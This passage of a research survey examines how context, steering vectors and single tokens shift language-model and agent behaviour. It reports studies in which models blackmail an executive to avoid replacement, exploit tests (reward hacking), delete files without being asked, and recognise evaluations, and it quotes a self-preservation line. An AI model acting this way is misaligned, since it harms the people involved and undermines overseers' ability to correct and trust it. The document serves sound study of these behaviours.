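$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $v$ is a vector of length 1 along the axis, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the position along the axis, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds $2v$ to $h$, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes.

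In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers at once reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. Lu and colleagues chose the best setting using the same kinds of tests, so the gain may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. When they replayed conversations in which a model had encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts, the capped model questioned the delusions or suggested seeking support from other people.

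These are good causal tests of whether an internal state affects what a model says. But the changes in context that produced the drift, new roles or many turns of emotional conversation, were large. The models also stayed close to the default character during coding, which suggests that this kind of drift may matter less for coding agents. None of the three was a frontier model, and the experiments did not include agents with tools.

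### Beliefs and tool use after a long context

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured changes in both stated opinions and tool use. They asked models about moral dilemmas, safety or political issues, had them complete a task, and asked again. In one task, two models debated opposite sides. In another, a model received up to 80,000 words of political writing, and in a third, it searched for material itself.

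To measure behavior, the researchers gave the model a practical task in which each available action implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the stated belief or the tool choice changed:

| Model | Debate: belief | Debate: tool use | Reading: belief | Reading: tool use | Research: belief | Research: tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
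| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |

A model's stated beliefs did not reliably predict its actions. After a debate, GPT-5 changed its stated belief more often than its tool choice, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its tool choice more often. In a separate test of persuasion, stated beliefs mostly changed in the first few rounds, but tool choices kept changing as the conversation went on.

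These rates include any changes that would have occurred if the same prompt had simply been repeated. For GPT-5's stated political beliefs, there were probably few such changes, since only 1.7% of the beliefs changed after the research task. Tool choices changed in at least 8.1% of cases in every condition, and some of those changes might also have occurred in a plain repeat. The choice of debate questions also made changes more likely. For the safety questions, the researchers chose requests that one of the two models accepted and the other refused.

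A model may also have good reason to change its answer after reading relevant facts. To test whether this explained the changes, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most closely related to each political question. With up to 200 sentences removed, Grok 4's answers still changed in 83% to 90% of cases on a selected set of conservative texts and topics. The researchers infer that the overall framing had more influence than specific information. However, 200 sentences may be only about a twentieth of an 80,000-word text, and they chose sentences by topic similarity, so useful evidence could have remained.

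In the experiment, accumulated context changed the model's answers and tool choices, after allowing for the noise floor. The experiment did not measure hidden states, so we cannot conclude from it whether the model entered a different internal state.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal representations of the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed conversations in which a chatbot came to describe itself as conscious or as a god. True and false answers to general science questions stayed on the expected sides, but those to questions related to the conversation swapped sides.

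Similarly, after the conversation about consciousness, the model's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about that topic, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. In a scripted argument between two chatbots about their own consciousness, the direction shifted back and forth depending on which chatbot was speaking. A science fiction story had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore interpret the change as role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model knows.

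The conversation changed the representation, but it is less clear whether the representation caused the answers. The researchers supplied the "Yes" or "No" token themselves and measured the representation at that token, where it could no longer influence the choice between them. In a separate steering experiment, the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so a direction that seems to mean "true" at the start may not mean the same thing fifteen turns later.

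### From an internal state to an agent's actions

Steering experiments provide the most direct evidence that an internal state changes an agent's actions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model from 2025. They had it write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then averaged the hidden states for each emotion to get a vector. These vectors represent emotion concepts, and the researchers do not claim that the model feels anything.

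In one test, the model manages a company's email and learns that it is about to be replaced. It also discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it has to write a function that adds up a list faster than is realistically possible. It can admit this or exploit a pattern in the tests, which is a form of reward hacking. The researchers steered the model with a vector only 5% as long as the typical hidden state:

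| Steering | Blackmails the executive | Exploits the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, changing the strength of "desperate" steering from −10% to +10% raised the rate of reward hacking from about 5% to 70%. In a published example of this steering, the model exploited the tests with no visible sign of desperation in its text. An internal state can therefore change an agent's actions without leaving an obvious trace in its reasoning.

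The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognized the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. The vectors mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current text. They did not represent a mood that persisted by itself, although attention could retrieve emotional information from earlier tokens.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar experiment based on real coding sessions. The company cut off transcripts just before the agent did something destructive, such as deleting files without being asked, and had the model continue from that point. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering toward frustration, paranoia or a cautious character had the opposite effect. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, puts the increase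 in destructive actions at about 4 percentage points and the decrease at 5 to 6.

A vector associated with calm reduced blackmail in one model, while similar vectors increased destructive actions in another. The models and tasks were different, but the contrast shows that we can't predict a vector's effect from the name of its emotion. Anthropic's explanation is that positive emotions push the model to act, while negative ones push it to stop and think. In ordinary sessions, positive emotion vectors also became more active before destructive actions and negative ones less active, but this evidence is correlational. The experiments used an earlier version of Mythos Preview in which destructive behavior was more common.

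The strength of the intervention also matters. In a session where the agent was searching for login credentials, amplifying a pattern associated with unsafe code made it stop and refuse. Suppressing the pattern also reduced the search, but the agent continued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the unwanted action and stronger amplification reduced it.

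*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered a model in 50 short agent scenarios and counted its tool calls and questions to the user. It concludes that vectors for five supposed traits mainly changed one thing, how independently the agent acted. However, two of its measures were opposites by definition, because an agent counted as autonomous if it never asked the user anything and as deferential if it did.

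A model may also internally represent its situation as a test. When Anthropic suppressed vectors related to this representation in Mythos Preview, the model cooperated modestly more with harmful requests, but the effects on deception and self-preservation were limited. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a model can represent the difference between a test and real use without mentioning it or acting on it strongly. Steering changed how often several models mentioned being tested. A detectable internal state may therefore have little effect on what an agent does.

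### Is a small change of context enough?

Steering changes a model's activations directly instead of through the context, so a strong steering effect does not show that a small edit to the context could produce the same internal state. A few experiments come closer to testing whether it could.

Sofroniew and colleagues varied the number in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and the emotion vectors changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. Because the rest of the prompt stayed the same, this is causal evidence that changing a number can alter an internal representation. The edit changes only a few characters, but it changes the meaning enough that a model should respond differently to a dangerous dose. The experiment did not measure whether the shift in the vectors affected the model's behavior.

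The same researchers compared six versions of the blackmail scenario, with 50 runs of each. In versions that led to more blackmail, the "desperate" pattern also tended to be stronger before the model began to answer. The evidence linking context, internal state and action is only correlational. The researchers wrote the six versions by hand, and other differences between them could have affected the blackmail rate.

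*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a specially trained model whose output contains a marker more often when the context looks like a test. Adding a short suffix to the instructions stating that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, and a suffix stating that it was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. A suffix about deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Steering with vectors worked less well than the suffixes, so the vectors may have captured only part of the change. Here too, a few words carried direct information about the situation, and the model's training had made the marker sensitive to that information.

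In the insider-trading study, changing the company's name shifted Llama-3.3-70B's decisions. This is a better example of a small change, because an employer's name gives a trader no reason to break the law. The name might make the context resemble a different kind of story, or it might shift the logits without changing any broader inference the model makes. The researchers recorded only the model's decisions, which fit either explanation.

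A transplant experiment could test whether the company name affects illegal trading by changing the situation the model infers. Researchers could run the scenario with two company names, measure a proposed internal state in each, and transfer only that part of the hidden state from one version to the other. If the rate of illegal trades changed with the transferred state while the name stayed the same, the inferred situation would explain at least part of the name's effect. Liu and Chu did similar transplants between reworded prompts, but they replaced the whole hidden state and measured only the probability of a single token.

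## Which tokens and steps decide how a run turns out?

Most tokens in a run could be different without changing how it ends, but a few can greatly change the odds. In some runs, one step accounts for most of the drop in the chance of success, while in others the chance falls gradually. With weaker models, the result can remain uncertain until the final step. Researchers tell these cases apart by restarting a run from the middle many times.

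### The resampling method

To test whether a token affects the outcome, researchers stop a run just before it, put in a different token, and let the model finish many times at a temperature above zero. They do the same with the original token, then compare the two distributions of outcomes. They can also have the model resample a whole sentence or agent step.

Suppose the refund agent writes "I will check the order" and then calls lookup_order. We test one swap in the sentence and one in the tool call, with 50 completions for each version:

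| Token at the test point | Runs that end correctly |
|---|---|
| Original token, at either point | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| "review" instead of "check" | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| escalate_case instead of lookup_order | 10 of 50 (20%) |

Changing the verb makes no difference, but changing the tool lowers the agent's success rate by 40 percentage points. With 50 completions per version, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With ten completions per version, the standard error would be 20 points, and the result would be much less certain.

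A swap can have a large effect but matter little on average. If the model picks lookup_order 95% of the time and escalate_case 5% of the time, its chance of success just before the choice is $0.95 \times 60\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 58\%$. Picking lookup_order raises that chance only to 60%, while the rare choice of escalate_case lowers it to 20%.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues for redrawing a step instead of deleting it, because deletion puts the agent in a situation it would not normally meet. It also points out that a step can have almost no direct effect on the final decision but a large total effect through the later choices it changes. For example, looking up a customer's history may have no bearing on whether a refund is due, but it could trigger a fraud check that ends in a refusal. Generating the rest of the run again after each redrawn step captures both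 the direct effect and the effect through later choices.

### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) proposed that replacing some tokens with a likely alternative during sampling leads to very different text. They call these forking tokens. They tested the idea on GPT-3.5, with 30 questions from each of seven tasks. For each question, the model wrote one answer, and the researchers recorded up to ten alternatives at every position, each with a probability of at least 5%. They had the model complete the answer 30 times from each alternative, and a second model extracted the final answers. They then used a statistical test to look for points where the distribution of final answers changed abruptly.

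| Task | Answers with at least one abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Multiple-choice algebra | 30% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 27% |
| Short stories with two possible endings | 7% |
| Tracking coin flips | 0% |

In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the model wrote "Mia" at token 34. After that, nearly all completions ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. More surprisingly, a token that doesn't name an answer can also change the outcome. In a mathematics problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the next token was an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

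Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how often sampling would reach the end of an answer without picking an alternative token that greatly changed the distribution of outcomes. The averages for the seven tasks ranged from 13% to 33%. Even if forks are rare, the chance of taking at least one can become high over a whole answer, as it does with rare rounding flips.

These figures may overstate the amount of forking. The researchers weighted each completion by its probability, which counts probability twice because likely completions already turn up more often in a sample. Two long completions can have enormously different probabilities, so one or two of the 30 could dominate an estimate and make it jump by chance.

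They suggest, but did not test, that a forking token may change which task or situation the model infers from its context, an idea close to Bigelow's later equation for balanced evidence. The method took a lot of computation, about a million tokens per answer. Later researchers looked for ways to find forks with less computation, and applied resampling to whole sentences and agent steps.

### Why uncertain tokens are often unimportant

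One way to look for forks that takes little compute is to find tokens where the model's prediction is uncertain. The usual measure is entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is high when several tokens have substantial probability. Two tokens at 50% each give 0.69, while a split of 99% and 1% gives 0.06. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small change in context can easily switch which one the model picks, but the switch may not affect how the run turns out.

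A token can have high entropy without affecting the final answer. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", to which a model may assign similar probabilities even though both lead to the same answer. The paper's own method, rollout-based forking token detection, therefore uses entropy only to choose candidates. It takes the five positions with the highest entropy, tries three other tokens at each, and generates ten completions per token. A position counts as a fork if, for at least one replacement, more than half of the completions reach a different final answer from the original.

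They applied it to versions of Qwen3-8B that judged whether two numbers in financial documents referred to the same fact. When training included written explanations, the forks were often words that stated the verdict, such as "different" and "not". When training used only rewards for correct answers, they were more often general connectors such as "but" and "because".

The test filters out many harmless synonyms, but it doesn't compare the results with completions from the original token. Suppose a question is so uncertain that 40% of completions give the other answer whatever token comes next. A replacement with no effect would still pass the threshold 17% of the time, and a position with three such replacements would count as a fork 42% of the time.

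The method can also miss forks where the model is confident. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes this as a problem with entropy in general, because a wrong step written with confidence has almost no entropy. It proposes instead prompting the model for its final answer at each candidate line break in a solution and measuring how much the distribution of answers has changed since the previous break.

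In one competition problem, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think wrote a solution with 128 line breaks, and the chance of success at each was estimated from 16 completions. Six of the ten points with the highest entropy came after the outcome was settled, when every completion was correct. The changes in the chance of success added up to 1.56 at the ten points chosen by the new signal, compared with 0.44 at the ten chosen by entropy. Some of this movement is noise, because two estimates from 16 completions typically differ by about 14 percentage points even if the true chance stays at 50%. The six points where forking was wasted are therefore clearer evidence against entropy than the ratio between the totals. In all eight combinations of model and benchmark, some version of the new signal matched the measured changes best.

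Uncertainty can still help choose where to branch. Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-Think with Confidence*, started 32 completions from a low-confidence token near the beginning of an answer instead of from the prompt, then took a majority vote. With three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, this used 3% to 30% fewer tokens. Accuracy was usually similar, but it fell from 66.9% to 62.1% for one model on science questions. Completions that share an opening save tokens wherever they branch, so the comparison does not show that the chosen tokens were decisive.

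### Resampling whole sentences

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied sentences instead of tokens, since sentences correspond more closely to steps of reasoning. They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distilled model and ten mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution, with an average length of 144 sentences. They completed the solution 100 times from each sentence, both with the original sentence and with a newly drawn one in its place. To exclude paraphrases, they counted only new sentences whose meaning differed enough from the original.

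They measured a sentence's importance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions of final answers:

$$D = \sum_a p_{\text{new}}(a) \ln \frac{p_{\text{new}}(a)}{p_{\text{original}}(a)}$$

Here $a$ ranges over the possible answers. For the refund agent's tool swap, where success falls from 60% to 20%, $D = 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 \ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.33$. For the change of verb, $D$ is zero.

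Sentences in which the model made a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked mattered more on average than those in which it recalled facts or did calculations. Bogdan and colleagues call the most influential sentences thought anchors. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It began by counting four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. The chance of success fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. The later calculations were necessary, but the model usually carried them out once it had this plan.

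When the researchers instead interrupted the model and demanded an immediate answer, sentence 13 appeared unimportant because the model had not yet done the calculation. Calculations appeared most important by this measure. The signal in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* also relies on demanding an early answer, so it could miss a plan whose benefit appears only later.

A model can also restate an idea after researchers remove the sentence that expressed it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) counted how many times they had to resample the text before the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, and called this number the sentence's resilience. They measured the sentence's effect only in completions where the idea never came back.

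One study tested four open reasoning models in a scenario where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", usually disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them hardly changed the outcome, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail were one of only two possible outcomes, a divergence of 0.003 would correspond to a shift in its probability from 50% to 54%. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had larger effects.

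This is evidence that the stated motive did little to cause the decision. The model could still have had a similar motive that it never wrote down, because the threat of replacement remained in the prompt. Planning sentences also matter partly because they are close to being the decision itself, as when one proposes to threaten the executive by email.

Macar and colleagues found that the effect of a replacement sentence depends on its source. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, some written by hand and some taken from other reasoning. On average, these had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself generated at that point had larger effects. Experiments that insert text from elsewhere may therefore underestimate how much a step matters. The immediate effects were more alike, with the model changing its plan after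 65% of handwritten insertions and 67% of its own sentences.

Some influences build up over many sentences instead of acting through a single decisive one. In another experiment, a model answered exam questions with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. The researchers chose 40 cases where the hint worked but the model's reasoning never mentioned it. They copied the first part of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model complete it 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, including how often the model reconsidered. The word "Wait" was 30% less common with the hint.

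### Can the first token commit a run?

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) argues that some runs become committed to a hallucination, a plausible but false statement, almost immediately. The experiments sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. On 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two contained hallucinations. One such prompt began, "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe".

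Before the first token, the model's predictions were identical in every run because the prompt was the same. Immediately after the first token, the average predictions of the correct and hallucinating runs differed clearly in 23 of 25 prompts. But runs with different first tokens have different contexts, so two groups of correct runs with different first tokens might also differ. Completing many runs from each first token would show more directly how much that token determines the answer.

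Akarlar tested whether a run's outcome could be changed by replacing its hidden state at one layer, soon after the start, with the state from a run that had the opposite outcome. The test used eight prompts with three trials each. At the most effective layer for each direction, the replacement corrupted 87.5% of correct runs but corrected only 33.3% of hallucinating ones. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is like a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

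The asymmetry may have a simpler explanation. When the model answered the same prompts again without any intervention, only 10.4% of its answers were correct. If the replacement merely disrupted a run and returned the model to its usual behavior, it would corrupt most correct runs and correct few wrong ones. The right baseline for the corruption rate is how often a fresh run hallucinates, but the paper uses the 10.4% as the baseline for both the corruption rate and the correction rate.

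The estimates are also imprecise. With 24 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the rescue rate runs from 18% to 53%. Replacing one state at layer 20 rescued 29.2% of runs in one part of the study and 12.5% in another, even at the same step. The rate rose from 12.5% to 33.3% when Akarlar replaced the state at four consecutive steps, but given this imprecision, the rise is weak evidence that a rescue needs sustained intervention.

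The hidden state before the first token predicted how often each prompt would lead to hallucination, with a correlation of 0.78. In this model, the prompt largely determined how likely hallucination was, and sampling determined whether it occurred in a given run.

### Decisive steps in coding agents

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, resampled whole agent runs. Their agent used Qwen3.6-27B to repair software in 150 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. To restart a failed run partway through, they repeated its recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and checked that the results matched. The agent then continued from the same transcript with the steps it had left. They estimated $V(h_t)$, the value of the history $h_t$ after $t$ steps, as the share of continuations that passed the task's tests.

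A failed run starts at the task's normal success rate and ends at zero, so all its gains and losses along the way must add up to that rate:

$$V(h_0) - V(h_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)\right]$$

If the agent normally solves a task 60% of the time, its chance of success in a failed run might fall by 50 percentage points at one step and 10 at another, or by 10 points at each of six steps. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if the largest drop is at least half the sum of all the drops, and erosion otherwise. Of 47 failed runs, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion.

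The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, most often when the agent was reading something rather than editing code. Reading doesn't change the software, but it can give the agent a wrong idea that guides its later edits. The typical run reached a point of no return about six steps later, after which its chance of success was below 15% with 95% confidence.

Reading the transcript is a poor way to find the decisive steps. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, tried to identify the first mistake in each run, and only 7 of their 162 labels named the decisive step. The researchers measured the chance of success before and after 95 labeled steps and found no drop at 64 of them. They used as few as 16 continuations on each side of a step, so they could have missed small drops, but they would have detected frequent large ones. A human annotator did little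 better, as the chance of success didn't drop at five of the ten labels tested.

For most tasks, no step was likely to decide the outcome, because the agent solved 77 of the 150 tasks in all eight of its initial attempts and 28 in none. The failed runs came from only 21 tasks, which it solved two to six times out of eight.

### How much can the last step decide?

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, studied the end of a run, using a medical benchmark called AgentClinic. An agent playing a doctor questions a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. For each model, they took 20 cases that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, with ten runs of each. They removed the final diagnosis from every run and had the model write it ten more times from the same history.

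| Model | Same result in all ten redraws | Correct in three to seven redraws |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% |

For the first three models, the interview settled the result in roughly half of the runs. In 17% to 34% of runs, the result of the final step was closer to 50/50. Ten redraws can make a result look more settled than it is, because a model with a 90% chance of being right will be right all ten times in 35% of tests. But choosing cases with mixed results probably made the final step look more important than it would be across all cases.

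GPT-5.6-Terra, the strongest of the four, also diagnosed some cases correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, but its diagnosis rarely changed once the interview was over. The difference between its successes and failures must therefore have come mainly from earlier in the run. One model cannot establish a trend, but this result shows that the task does not inherently leave the diagnosis undecided after the interview.

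Gill and colleagues also trained a small network to predict success from an agent's actions and their results so far. On τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, it made a confident prediction before the end in 45% of runs and was right 84% of the time. Stopping those runs at that point would have saved 20% of all steps. If those runs were of average length, the prediction typically came a little past halfway. On AgentClinic, predictions made partway through were close to chance.

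The last step has less influence in τ²-bench because success depends mainly on the state of a database. Once the refund agent has paid the wrong customer, a better closing message cannot undo the payment. When the outcome is a judgment the model writes at the end, as in AgentClinic, a weaker model can gather the same evidence and still reach a different answer.

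## How does one changed token become a different series of actions?

A changed token can lead to a different action if it is part of the tool call, such as the tool's name or a digit in an order number, or if it is part of the reasoning before the call and makes a different call more likely. The tool then returns a different result, which enters the context and influences later steps. The difference can also disappear, so two runs can do the same work in different words or reach the same result through different actions.

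### From reasoning to action to context

Hydari and Iqbal put their agent cycle into three equations:

$$A_r = \text{Parse}(Y_r)$$

$$O_r = \mathcal{E}(A_r; E_r)$$

$$S_{r+1} = \text{Update}(S_r, Y_r, A_r, O_r)$$

Here $Y_r$ is the model's text in round $r$, $A_r$ is the action, $O_r$ is the observation and $S_r$ is the agent's state. The outside systems are $\mathcal{E}$, and their current condition is $E_r$.

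The first two steps can each erase a difference. Parsing picks out the tool call, so the refund agent takes the same action whether it first writes "I'll pull up the order" or "Let me find this order". Two different calls can also return the same observation, for example when searches for "refund policy" and "refund rules" find the same page.

The third step can preserve a difference between two runs even when both take the same action and get the same result, because the new state also includes the model's text. Suppose one run's reasoning mentions possible fraud and the other's doesn't. Both may look up the order and see the same record, but the word "fraud" remains in the first run's context and can affect its next decision.

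The reasoning that an agent writes before a tool call can change which action it takes. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this in two small Qwen models, using pairs of agent histories that differed in whether a certain file was locked, and recorded whether the agent's next command moved the file. In one set of pairs, the agent moved the locked file 4 times when it used its own reasoning and 39 times when the experimenters replaced that reasoning with reasoning written for the unlocked version. When the reasoning was held fixed, switching the history changed whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs.

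This is causal evidence that an agent's command can depend more on the reasoning just before it than on the facts earlier in the context. However, the swapped reasoning was wrong about the file, which is a much larger change than a different verb.

### Two attempts at one Django task

Bjarnason and colleagues give an example in which the first difference is only a verb. The task comes from SWE-bench Verified and concerns Django, a framework for building websites in Python. The agent had to let programmers loop directly over a Paginator, an object that splits a long list into pages. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, at temperature zero in a minimal scaffold called nano-agent. They compared two of its runs:

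| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First 93 tokens | Same as run 2 | Same as run 1 |
| Reasoning from token 94 | "Let me search for the Paginator class" | "Let me check the Django source code" |
| First tool call | Searches one file, django/core/paginator.py | Searches the whole folder django/core/ |
| Edit | Puts the new code in the wrong place, which breaks Python's syntax | Puts the new code in the right place |
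| Outcome | Fails | Succeeds |

Batching or caching on the server could have caused the split at token 94, but the researchers did not trace the cause.

They argue that the change of phrasing led to a broader search, which led to a more careful reading of the code and a correct edit. The order of events fits this account, but a single pair of runs can't establish it. Run 1 had already guessed the correct file, and the mistake that made it fail came later, in the edit. Perhaps it saw too little of the surrounding code because its search was narrow, or perhaps either run could have made the same mistake.

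Opposite outcomes are common even when the wording makes no difference. If the agent had a 30% chance of completing this task whichever verb it used, two runs would have opposite outcomes $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$ of the time. Resampling from "search" and from "check" could show whether the verb changes the agent's chance of success.

### Early divergence in 60,000 runs

The Django runs are two of 60,000 in the study. Bjarnason and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of the same model trained further for coding) and Devstral-2, a coding model with 123 billion parameters. They ran each model in two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature and at temperature zero. They ran each of these 12 setups ten times on each of the 500 tasks. The runs contained 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 each.

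Most pairs of runs diverged almost at once. For two models in nano-agent, the table shows the median position of the first different token, counted from the start of the model's output, and how the share of tasks solved varied over the ten rounds of 500 tasks.

| Model | Temperature | Median first different token | Average tasks solved | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 5 | 31.4% | 1.0 points |
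| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 56 | 20.4% | 1.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 9 | 16.4% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 32 | 16.4% | 1.2 points |

Temperature zero delayed the first difference, by a factor of 11 for DeepSWE-preview, but the difference still typically appeared within the first 1% of the trajectory. The delay did not make the scores steadier. DeepSWE-preview's standard deviation was the same at both temperatures. Qwen3-32B's was higher at temperature zero, but that could be due to chance because each estimate uses only ten scores. DeepSWE-preview also solved far fewer tasks at temperature zero, while Devstral-2 showed no clear effect.

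Across the 12 setups, the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature zero solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, so someone who ran it only once could have reported any score in that range.

Changing the scaffold had a much larger effect. At its recommended temperature, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. The scaffolds build different contexts, but they also differ in other ways, such as the limit on tool calls, which is 500 in nano-agent and 100 in R2E-Gym.

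For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, pass@1 was 63.5%, pass@5 was 76.2% and pass^5 was 49.1%. The agent solved about half of the tasks in all five attempts, and roughly another quarter in only some of them.

The paper describes its largest gap, 24.9 points, in two incompatible ways. The introduction and conclusion describe it as the largest gap between the optimistic measure, pass@k, and the pessimistic one, pass^k. The results section describes it as the largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5, which occurred with Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero. Only the second description can be right, because two gaps between pass@5 and pass^5 are larger than 24.9 points. DeepSWE-preview's scores of 52.9% and 15.5% are 37.4 points apart, and Devstral-2's scores in nano-agent are 27.1 points apart. The tables list only pass@1, which was 35.4% for the setup with the 24.9-point rise, so its pass@5 must have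 been about 60.3%.

### Why the first different token says little

As with rare rounding flips, some difference in the text becomes almost certain over a long run. If two runs have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of differing at each token, the chance that they are still identical after $N$ tokens is $0.999^N$:

| Tokens | Chance that the runs are identical |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
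| 10,000 | 0.005% |

The real runs diverged much faster. If the chance of a difference were the same at every token, a median of 56 would imply a chance of about 1.2% per token, and a median of 5 would imply about 13%.

Whether two runs do the same work depends on how many of their differences matter. As a rough model, suppose that the runs differ at 1 in 1,000 tokens and that only one difference in a hundred changes what the agent does. Over 10,000 tokens, there would be about ten differences, and the chance that at least one of them mattered would be $1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10000} = 9.5\%$. The runs would almost never have the same text, but they would do the same work about 90% of the time. If half of the differences mattered, the statistics for where the text first diverges would be the same, but the agent would be far less predictable.

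The first difference that affects the result is a more useful measure. *SWE-Trail* (2026) uses a language model to find the earliest lasting difference relevant to the outcome between a successful and a failed run on the same coding task. The instructions exclude changes of wording, harmless reordering and different ways of reading the same material. In the 44 cases where the method found such a point, the runs differed in their hypothesis about the problem, their edit or how they tested it.

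None of the 44 received the label for locating the relevant code, the kind of difference that Bjarnason and colleagues consider decisive in the Django case. But the labels come from reading transcripts. When Shen and colleagues checked similar labels by resampling, few matched the steps where the chance of success fell.

### Do agents repeat their actions?

Comparing tool calls mostly avoids counting harmless differences in wording. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 19 short tasks involving contacts, calendars, email and calculations. Each model did each task ten times at temperature 1. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so differences between runs had to come from the model or its server.

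To compare the order of tools in two runs, the study counts the edits that would turn one sequence into the other, as Rabanser and colleagues do, and adjusts for length:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edits}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

For example, suppose one run looks up an order and pays a refund, and another also checks the refund policy between those two steps. The sequences have two and three calls and differ by one edit, so their similarity is $1 - 1/3 = 0.67$.

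The average similarity was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for their arguments. The final messages were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons. The average similarity of arguments was 0.52 for vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 for more specific tasks.

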